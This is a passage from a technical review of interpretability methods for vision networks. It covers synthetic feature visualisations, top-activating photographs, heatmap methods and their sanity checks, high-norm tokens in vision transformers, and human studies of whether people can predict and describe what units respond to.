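For the same unit, the static has the highest total at λ = 0, the swirl at λ = 1 and the wheel at λ = 2. Someone who saw only the wheel would call this a wheel unit, without knowing that it responds more than twice as strongly to static. If λ is very large, the activation hardly matters and every unit gets nearly the same picture, the one with the lowest R. That picture is blank under a simple smoothness penalty and a plausible photograph under a penalty that favours realistic photographs, even for a unit that responds to nothing recognisable.

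Offert argues that visualisation therefore both enables and impedes intuitive interpretation. People have no intuitions about a space with hundreds of dimensions, so they need a picture. But reducing the dimensions to something visible and adding the penalty are both acts of interpretation, and they happen before anyone looks at the picture. A related idea is perceptual bias, the difference between how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how it does. On this view, a more legible picture is less faithful, because the penalty replaces the network's way of representing images with a human one. That is too strong as a general rule, because the penalty changes little if a unit does respond most to something people can recognise.

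Researchers also adjust the method itself and keep a change if it makes the pictures more intelligible, according to an essay on the website of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems. Intelligible pictures are then weak evidence that the network's units are intelligible, since researchers chose the method to produce such pictures. According to the same essay, nobody has conclusively shown that the fine patterns are irrelevant to natural images. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied make this a serious concern, because penalising unnatural patterns could hide some of what the model uses.

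Synthetic images can still suggest hypotheses. Offert discusses images that Gabriel Goh generated using a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images for the least pornographic end of the scale showed hills and streams, which Goh attributed to the harmless examples in the training set. Checking that explanation would require the training images, which Yahoo did not release.

### Whether networks process synthetic images like photographs

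A synthetic image is meant to explain how a network responds to photographs, so it should activate similar units to those photographs in each layer. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They made synthetic images for units in the last layer, where each unit's preferred class is known, and compared the activations of each image in every layer with those of photographs of the same class.

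Their scale runs from 0, the similarity between photographs of different classes, to 1, the similarity between photographs of the same class:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

If the three similarities were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, the score would be 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. Similarity rose in the last third, but this is weak evidence of shared processing because the search had optimised the pictures to activate the final layer. The test covers only class units, in one network and with one visualisation method, but a good picture should be easiest to recognise for class units.

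Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its lowest activation, 0, and its highest, 10, and has to predict its activation for a new image. If they always guess 5, they will be wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always a possible unit with the same two pictures for which the method is wrong by at least 5. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to 0 or to 10. This worst-case result doesn't show that pictures from trained networks are usually uninformative, but it does mean that confidence in them has to come from other evidence about the network.

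The paper recommends using synthetic images for exploration, not confirmation, and always alongside photographs. It also shows that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic images misleading while barely changing how it processes photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on the synthetic images.

### The strongest photographs

Photographs avoid the problem of unfamiliar input, but they contain many things besides the feature that activates the unit. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, compares them to a cluttered snapshot of a bird, which helps a beginner less than a field guide's drawing of its distinguishing marks. She considers synthetic images closer to the drawing, at least for explaining a class. The results from Inception-V1 weaken that comparison because the network seems to process synthetic images and photographs differently, whereas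 birdwatchers recognise a drawing of a robin and the bird itself by the same marks.

Mann also observes that what an example represents depends on how it was chosen. The examples are usually the few photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 images, and the nine that activate it most strongly all contain dogs. Those nine are 0.09% of the images that activate the unit. The table shows what the full set might contain.

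| Activation | Images | Dogs | Other furry animals | Rugs and woolly coats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 900 | 540 | 270 | 90 |
| 4 to 6 | 3,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Below 4 | 6,000 | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

Only 21% of the images show dogs. "Dog" fits the top nine perfectly, but "shaggy texture" fits the whole table better. A second unit with the same top nine might respond to dogs at every level, and a third might respond to dogs and, more weakly, to cars. All three units would look the same in the usual display. Showing nine pictures from each level would probably distinguish them, though small samples can miss rarer contents. Nine random pictures would miss rugs and coats 4% of the time (0.7⁹) in the band from 4 to 6, where they make up 30% of the images, and 39% of the time in the band from 6 to 8, where they make up 10%.

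Weak activations need cautious interpretation too. When a layer stores features in overlapping directions, some of a unit's weak activity may be interference from other features. The rugs might then have little to do with what the unit contributes to the output. Researchers can check this by removing the unit and measuring how the output changes on images from each activation level, but if they look only at the strongest images, they won't know that they need to.

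### Heatmaps

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, propose a way of making heatmaps that needs only the model's input and output.

1. Draw a small grid in which each cell is randomly set to 1 (keep) with probability p, or otherwise to 0 (hide).
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells so that the edges are soft.
3. Crop it to the size of the image at a random position. The result is a mask, M.
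4. Multiply the image I by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the model's score, f.
5. Repeat this with N masks and average them, giving more weight to masks with higher scores.

The importance of pixel j is

S(j) = (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(j),

where E[M] is the average value of a mask and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Apart from the soft edges, this is the average score when pixel j is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. The same calculation works for a unit if f is its activation.

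Suppose a photograph has two regions, a wheel and some sky. The score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the wheel, 0.1 with only the sky and 0 with neither. If each mask occurs once, the wheel's importance is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the sky's is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The sky gets 0.5 even though hiding it lowers the score by only 0.1, because the wheel is visible in half of the masks that keep the sky. The values are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

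The masks make the map smooth. With a grid of seven cells across a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map can't show whether the model uses the whole wheel or a few spokes. Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse masks because hiding single pixels at random can disturb the model unpredictably and would require many more samples. SmoothGrad, another smoothing method, adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their heatmaps. The result looks cleaner, but it describes the noisy copies as well as the original.

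Colour can also mislead. Programs often stretch each map so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red. A map with values of 0.85 and 0.5 then looks the same as one with values of 0.51 and 0.5, although the second map's values are almost equal. Some methods also produce negative values for evidence against a class. If the display uses absolute values, the maps (3, −2, 0) and (−3, 2, 0) look identical even though they are opposites.

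Mann points out that even an accurate heatmap marks a region rather than a visual feature. If a wheel is highlighted, the unit might be responding to its roundness, its dark colour or the texture of the rubber. Heatmaps also cannot show properties of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast.

A heatmap that highlights the object does not necessarily show what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a model uses the road to recognise cars, an accurate map will highlight the road, and a comparison with a box drawn around the car will count this as a mistake. They instead delete pixels in the map's order of importance and measure how quickly the model's score falls. However, altering an image can introduce new evidence. In the reverse test, which adds pixels to a plain background, an oval patch may look like a balloon, so they start from a blurred copy of the photograph.

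### Randomisation tests for heatmaps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that reflects learning should change substantially in both tests.

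When the network's weights were randomised, maps of plain gradients changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer according to their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps as before. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

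For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on whether the maps showed absolute or signed values. Both methods multiply gradients by values from the image, so the image's structure remains visible. When the maps showed absolute values, a bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the signs were kept. An observer of the absolute-value maps could easily have mistaken the randomised network for the trained one.

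Later work shows that a method can fail the weight test for reasons other than ignoring the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that ImageNet photographs often contain a single object in the centre. A method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network, so the two maps can match even if the method is sensitive to the model. They placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. In their example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

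A method can also pass the randomisation test without being informative. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that heatmaps made of random noise do extremely well, because two noise patterns have almost nothing in common. They also explain why an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever weights the later layers have. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers also carry information past the randomised ones. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

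The test is therefore useful for catching methods that behave like edge detectors, but not for ranking the others. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a new heatmap method on 100 ImageNet images. After full randomisation, the average correlation with the original maps was 0.278, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4%. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights, but they could still be inaccurate, since pure noise would have scored even better.

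### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers can also distort a map because some of their tokens have unusually high norms (a token's norm is the length of its vector). In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that these tokens occur mostly in uninformative background areas and that the network reuses them for internal computations. According to the summary of their work in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), these tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do and more about the whole image.

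The high-norm tokens are real parts of the representation, but a map that shows them as information about a patch of sky creates a display artefact. If a unit's direction has length 1, its activation at a patch is the token's norm times the cosine of the angle between the token and that direction. Suppose that, for a wheel unit, the token at a wheel patch has a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.9, and the token at a sky patch has a norm of 500 and a cosine of 0.2. The activations are 45 and 100, so the unit's map is brighter in the sky than on the wheel. Dividing each token by its norm before drawing the map would give 0.9 for the wheel and 0.2 for the sky.

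Darcet and colleagues address the cause by adding tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. A network trained with registers uses them for its internal computations, and the map leaves them out. They report that this removed the high-norm patches entirely in both supervised and self-supervised models and made the maps smoother. For models already trained without registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the neurons that create the high norms, which gives a cleaner map of the edited model rather than of the original.

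Whether a token counts as high-norm depends on the cut-off. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the top 2% of norms in each model, so even a model whose norms barely vary has outliers. Anyone checking a model should therefore look at how far the highest norms are from the rest. Even without high-norm tokens, a map can still highlight a patch because of something elsewhere in the image, as happened with the "Despair" unit.

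### Controls for a display

A convincing picture may reflect the method rather than the unit, so researchers need to know how convincing the method's pictures are when there is nothing particular to find. One comparison is with random directions in the same layer. Offert cites early work in which arbitrary directions produced pictures as meaningful as those for chosen units. Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotated channels matched far fewer concepts than the original channels, so an impression of meaning can be a poor guide to how specific a unit is. Suppose viewers can name 60 of 80 units, but also 40 of 80 random directions shown in the same way. The success rate for units is 75%, but only the 25-point difference is evidence that they are clearer than random directions.

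Comparing a trained unit with one from a network with random weights tests whether the pattern in the trained unit's photographs depends on training. Untrained networks already encode colour, so nine photographs that strongly activate an untrained unit may all be green. If the trained unit's photographs have no more in common than that, they are not evidence of a learned feature.

Displays should also cover several activation levels. Photographs should be sampled from the unit's whole activation range. Heatmaps should include images that barely activate the unit, and all of them should use the same colour scale, because scaling each map separately makes weak responses look as definite as strong ones. Synthetic images should similarly be checked at several values of λ.

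Researchers should fix the selection rule before anyone sees the pictures. It should specify which units to show, how many images to take from each level, how to crop them, which penalty to use and how to colour the maps. The same rule should apply to the random units and random weights. Otherwise, a researcher can adjust the settings until a unit looks clear, or show only the units that already do.

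*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which uses prompts rather than images to interpret neurons, separates checks that a method must pass from those that only limit its conclusions. Two tests against chance must succeed before anyone interprets a neuron, and seven others measure how much the result depends on choices such as the number of prompts. The same division would suit image displays. If random units or random weights produce equally convincing displays, researchers have no basis for naming the unit. A name that fits only at the highest activation level or at one value of λ may still be useful if researchers state that restriction.

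## Testing whether people can predict and describe what a unit responds to

People may be unsure what a unit responds to even when they see an accurate display of it. Researchers test this by showing people the display and asking them to predict the unit's response to a new image or to describe in words what the unit responds to. Both tasks measure whether people can recognise the unit's visual feature, but not whether the feature is salient.

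### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice test that the comparison described earlier, between neurons and dictionary directions, is based on. Participants see nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new photographs, the query images, belongs with the strongly activating set. The units were channels of GoogLeNet, and the reference images were either photographs or synthetic images.

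In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to chance, so the query images alone provided little information about the correct answer. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

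A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% if the image was a photograph and 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the ten experts. In the first experiment, channels that looked especially clear in earlier publications were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison used only nine hand-picked channels, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

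The advantage of photographs fits the later finding that GoogLeNet processes synthetic images and photographs differently. Synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early so that the activations matched, the images showed hardly anything meaningful.

Borowski and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by taking the query images from the two extremes of each channel's activation range, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what people learn from the references than to a typical value. The researchers also report that when they looked through the trials themselves, they were often surprised that participants had answered correctly and could not explain how.

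### The same test on nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units from each network by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the later layers of convolutional networks, which usually have more units, would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit.

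The participants were online workers, so the researchers checked that they were paying attention. Workers had to pass practice trials, answer at least four of five obvious trials correctly, and finish neither too quickly nor too slowly. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 met all the criteria. Nearly a fifth of the rest were rejected only because the worker had already taken part.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and few of the differences between networks were statistically significant. People did worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks that had them. Training a ResNet-50 to withstand malicious changes to its input made its synthetic images more helpful, but photographs still helped far more.

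These scores depended heavily on the extreme query images. The researchers repeated the test on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method, using less extreme queries and the same kind of references. In the mildest version, the strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. It still activated the unit more than almost any other image, but accuracy fell sharply. In a harder version, accuracy fell close to chance when the references were synthetic. Units that people found clear in the easy version were not necessarily clear in the harder ones.

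One could object that the harder test is unfair because moderate activations may reflect a different behaviour from strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations of the units they plotted have a single peak and tail off smoothly. But the number of images can change smoothly with activation even when their contents change, as in the earlier example of a unit whose strongest images show dogs and whose weaker ones show rugs. The fall in accuracy could therefore mean that people misunderstood the strong images, or that they understood them and the unit responds to other things at lower levels. In both cases, recognising a unit's strongest images is not enough to predict its ordinary behaviour.

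### Right answers without knowing the unit

Another problem is that participants can use the weakly activating references to rule out a query image without knowing what the unit responds to, as in the earlier example of the monkey. Three of Borowski's participants said these references were important to their decisions.

In their 2026 comparison of six transformers, Colin and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the strong references with images that carry little or no information about the unit and keeping the weak ones. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

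The table shows two ways to correct the ordinary scores for this.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the room above the control score | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the control scores reverses the ranking and puts the transformer ahead. But a score can rise by at most 40 points from 60.0% and by 46.4 points from 53.6%, so subtraction favours the model with the lower control score. The last row allows for this. Suppose participants recognise the unit in a share k of trials and always answer those correctly, while in the rest they do only as well as in the control, with accuracy b. The ordinary score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

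k = (s − b) / (1 − b).

For the ResNet-50, this is 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575, and for the transformer it is 0.264 / 0.464 = 0.569, so the two are almost equal. The control therefore shows that small differences in the ordinary test are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the transformer is clearer. It also does little to weaken the main conclusion of Zimmermann and colleagues, who considered differences between models practically relevant if they were about ten points or more.

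Researchers can make elimination harder within the forced-choice format by matching the classes of the weak images to those of the strong ones, as the earlier comparison of neurons with dictionary directions did. They can also change the images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether participants could choose which of two manipulated images would activate a unit more strongly, since someone who understands a unit should be able to predict the effect of a change. If both images come from the same photograph, participants can't use its class to choose between them. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic images also helped in this test, but no more than strongly activating photographs did.

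### Clicking where a unit responds

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced-choice test with two others. To measure *localizability*, they ask people to click where they expect the unit to respond in a new image. To measure *semanticity*, which an earlier version of the paper called nameability, they ask for a one-sentence description of the unit. Participants in both tests see a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the unit strongly, and RISE heatmaps of those photographs. They see no weakly activating images, so they cannot answer by elimination.

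The units came from SAEs trained on the last layer of each model. The shorter conference version, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by Colin, Oliver and Serre, describes the sampling. The researchers took one image from each of a range of broader ImageNet categories and kept the three units that mattered most to the model's prediction for that image, which gave 1,677 trials per model. They estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Foundation models don't predict ImageNet classes themselves, so the researchers used a linear classifier on top of each model to make the predictions.

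The full study also removed dense units, which are active on a large share of inputs. One unit can matter for many images, so the number of distinct units ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in the supervised base-size transformer.

This design covers many units but measures each one imprecisely. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, the model's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.014 when the researchers recalculated it from random sets of 30 neurons, and 0.028 when they kept all 80 but used only one image and three answers for each. The standard deviation for sets of 60 neurons, 0.006, is misleadingly low because those sets contained three quarters of the neurons in the reference score. Still, the results support spending a limited budget on more units if the aim is to score whole models.

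The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed 13,400, from 377 participants who passed quality checks specified in advance. The conference version reports only the clicking test, with 228 participants, or about 40 per model.

The score for a click depends on the RISE heatmap of the new image. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the share with a value below the map's mean. The score is then

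- 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is at most p_μ,
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) if p is higher.

A click on a pixel with the mean value, p_μ, scores 0.5. If p_μ is 0.6, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875, and a click at p = 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25. This puts broad and narrow heatmaps on a common scale.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking would not usually average 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any value of p, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. This is 0.45 when p_μ is 0.6 and 0.30 when p_μ is 0.9, which can happen if a map has one small bright region.

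People who don't understand a unit may click on the main object rather than at random, and this will often be correct because the units were important for classifying the image. The instructions warned participants that the target was not necessarily related to the main object. A stricter baseline would use clicks from people who had not seen the unit's pictures.

### Describing a unit in words

A correct click, like a heatmap, marks a region rather than a visual feature, so it doesn't show which feature the participant had in mind. The descriptions provide some of this information, and Colin and colleagues score them in two ways. *Plausibility* is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and the regions where the unit responds in the images that activate it most. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit, measured with a language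 model's representations of the text.

The researchers measure plausibility on small crops around the unit's response, because people can score well on whole images by naming the main object. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on whole images, but on the crops "stingray" scores 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.290.

Plausibility still tests a description only against images that activate the unit strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that human ratings made this way measure only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. Suppose a collection has 2,000 images of animals, including 400 of dogs, and a unit responds strongly to only 100 images, all of shaggy dogs. "Dog" and "animal" both have a recall of 100%. But the unit responds strongly to only 25% of the dog images and 5% of the animal images,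 so anyone who used "animal" to predict its response would usually be wrong. CLIP may give the vaguer word a lower score, as it did for the stingray, but that score doesn't depend on the other 1,900 animal images.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating how well a description fits a unit's activations across all inputs. Showing raters a uniform sample would be expensive, so the researchers use importance sampling to select the images most valuable to rate. They report that this reduces the cost about thirtyfold.

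Another concern is that CLIP, one of the six models, also provides the plausibility score. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other models that compare images and text. Among the base-size transformers, the supervised one always came first and SigLIP last. CLIP's position was less stable. It led the foundation models when CLIP was the scorer, but when another model, BLIP, was the scorer, it scored 0.316, well below DINOv2 (0.372) and DINOv3 (0.370).

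### Results for the six models

The table gives the median scores for both tests. The researchers scored the same clicks again using HSIC, a second method of making heatmaps. The last two columns come from the conference version. Coarse alignment is the percentage of cases in which a model and people choose the same odd one out from three images of different kinds of things, where guessing would give 33%.

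| Model | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | ImageNet accuracy | Coarse alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.269 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
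| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

The four foundation models are all base-size, so the fair comparison is with ViT-B. With RISE heatmaps, DINOv2 and SigLIP score about 15 points lower than ViT-B, and DINOv3 and CLIP about six points lower. With HSIC heatmaps, DINOv2 scores nine points lower, SigLIP 16, and DINOv3 and CLIP less than two. The small supervised model, ViT-S, scores higher than all four foundation models with RISE but lower than DINOv3 and CLIP with HSIC.

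The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP have less recognisable units than ViT-B is therefore much stronger than the evidence about DINOv3 and CLIP. The two heatmap methods aren't fully independent, because both alter the image and measure how the unit's activation changes. If an alteration creates misleading patterns, both maps may be wrong in the same place, and a participant who clicked correctly would lose points under both methods.

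The SAEs could also affect the comparison. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and counted a unit as stable if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of some unit in the other SAE. The share of stable units ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Restricting the analysis to stable units changed no model's localizability by more than 0.033, and both supervised models still scored higher than the rest. However, the criterion is loose. By the formula Li used to compare units from different training runs, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has an error of at least 0.75 before the later layers run, which is three times his limit.

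### Confidence and accuracy

Participants in the description test also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest localizability of the six models and the second-lowest plausibility. This may be because the images that activate a DINOv2 unit most strongly look alike, so people readily name the object in all of them, even though the unit responds to something else about the images.

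Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in every choice. When the references were photographs, confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones for almost all of the networks. When the references were synthetic images, this was true of at most two networks. Confidence may therefore help predict whether a single answer is correct, depending on the kind of reference image, but it can't replace a test of accuracy when comparing models.

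This also affects studies in which raters judge how interpretable a unit looks, such as the blind comparison of SAE units with neurons described earlier. Its ratings show that the SAE units looked clear to the raters, but they don't show whether the raters could have predicted where the units respond.

### Focal and diffuse units

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish the models with recognisable units from the others. The strongest candidate was locality, the degree to which a unit responds to a small part of the image. They measure it on heatmaps with the Hoyer formula

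H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, √n is 2 and the denominator is 1, so H is 2 minus the ratio of the two sums.

| Heatmap | ‖x‖₁ | ‖x‖₂ | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 0.74 |
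| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers averaged H over each unit's nine strongest images and then over each model's units. Across the six models, this average correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because people can see where to look when a map has one small bright region on an animal's ear, but they have to guess what matters when it covers most of the animal and some of the grass. DINOv3, whose training objective explicitly promotes local features, has about the same ImageNet accuracy as DINOv2, but its localizability is nearly nine points higher.

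The formula does not depend on where the bright pixels are. In a two-by-two image, (1, 1, 0, 0) has its bright pixels side by side and (1, 0, 0, 1) has them in opposite corners, but H is 0.59 for both. To capture grouping, the researchers also measured how much the heatmap files could be compressed, since scattered patterns compress less. Models with more compressible maps tended to do better on all three measures, but only the correlation with agreement was statistically significant.

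The display could explain part of the link between locality and recognisability, since participants saw these heatmaps in both tests. A diffuse map gives them less information, even if the unit responds to something they would recognise in a better display. But scoring clicks against heatmaps doesn't automatically favour focal units, because random clicks score lowest on maps with a small bright region. Plausibility doesn't depend on where participants click.

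Zimmermann and colleagues found evidence against locality as a general explanation. They tested whether units with more local contrast in their activation maps were easier for people to interpret, and found correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 in seven convolutional networks. How sparsely a unit responded was not a reliable predictor either. They compared neurons within each network and used a different test and different measures, so the two findings can both be true. But if focal responses make units recognisable, focal units should also be easier to recognise than diffuse ones from the same model. Comparing units within each of the six transformers would be more informative than comparing the six models' averages.

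### Agreement with people about broad categories

The other correlate was coarse alignment, which is how closely a model matches people's judgments of similarity between broad kinds of things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On the THINGS dataset, it correlated with localizability at 0.84 and with plausibility and agreement at 0.85. On the Levels dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant.

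Fine-grained alignment, which concerns similarity between things of the same kind, such as two species of butterfly, was not significantly related to any of the scores. The models may differ too little on it for a relationship to show, since they all scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on the fine-grained dataset in the conference version.

Colin and colleagues also measured the overlap between the image regions a model relies on and those people attend to. This overlap correlated at only 0.14 to 0.30 with the three scores. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results do not support the idea that a model has recognisable units because it relies on the regions people attend to.

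The evidence for coarse alignment is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports how localizability correlates with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48), fine-grained alignment (−0.41) and coarse alignment (0.84). These appear to be ordinary linear correlations, although the paper calls them rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. All three match the linear correlations in the conference version, and calculating the linear correlation for coarse alignment from the published scores also gives 0.84. The rank correlation for coarse alignment is about 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

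The accuracy of the SAEs' reconstructions predicts localizability just as well, with a rank correlation of −0.77. The SAEs reconstruct about 71% of the variance in the activations of the two supervised models, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain the supervised models' lead, because their SAEs are the least accurate. But if the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct is also the hardest to interpret, the supervised models may score well because the test leaves more of that part out. Six models are too few to choose between this explanation and the one Colin and colleagues give.

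### Capability and interpretability

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's performance is unrelated to how recognisable its units are. They compare the three interpretability scores with performance on ImageNet classification, image segmentation, and telling which regions belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations is statistically significant.

With six models, however, a linear correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is −0.48, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate positive one. The correlation between segmentation and plausibility is −0.77 (p = 0.072). All six correlations for classification and segmentation are negative, as they would be if there were a trade-off, but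 they are not independent evidence because they come from the same models.

The same caution applies to the positive findings. The paper reports more than 30 correlations across these six models, so one or two could be significant by chance. The two supervised models also had the highest localizability, so almost any property that separates them from most of the others will correlate with localizability. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that having only six models limits statistical power and prevents them from separating properties that vary together.

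High accuracy doesn't determine how recognisable a model's units are. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differ clearly in localizability. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found no relationship between accuracy and the forced-choice scores with photographs in their nine networks. Anyone choosing a model for its recognisable units would therefore have to test the units themselves.

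### Limits to one layer and to recognisability

The six-model comparison covers only the last layer of each model. In a supervised model, that layer feeds the classifier directly, so one would expect its units to follow the categories people use as labels. The comparison also uses units chosen for their importance to ImageNet classification, which is closer to the supervised models' training task than to that of DINOv2 or SigLIP. Units from a middle layer, or ones that matter for another task, could produce a different ranking.

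In the forced-choice test, a layer's average score rose with its depth in the CLIP transformer (rank correlation 0.64) and, more weakly, in a CLIP-trained ResNet. The other seven networks showed no significant trend. Testing the last layer may therefore give CLIP its highest scores. Almost all the models in the 2026 study were the same base size, so the gap between supervised and foundation models may differ for larger models.

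None of these tests measures whether people care about the visual feature a unit responds to, so the watermark unit could get a nearly perfect score. Selecting units for their importance to the model does not prevent this, because a shortcut can be important to a model too. To test for salience as well, researchers could ask a separate group to name the features they use to tell the classes apart, before anyone sees the units. They could then count how many of those features appear in the descriptions of units that people can also locate.

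## Scoring units without people

Testing units with people is too expensive to cover a whole model. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) puts the cost of the forced-choice experiment on nine networks at $12,000 or more for 767 units, or about $16 per unit. At that price, testing all 12,288 units of one SAE of the size Chiaburu and colleagues trained would cost about $190,000. Researchers therefore want scores that a computer can calculate, using labelled images, a model of image similarity or a language model in place of people. These scores reflect human understanding only as far as the replacement gives the same answers as people.

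### Network Dissection

The Network Dissection method of Bau and colleagues compares where a unit responds with where people have marked a concept.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the collection.
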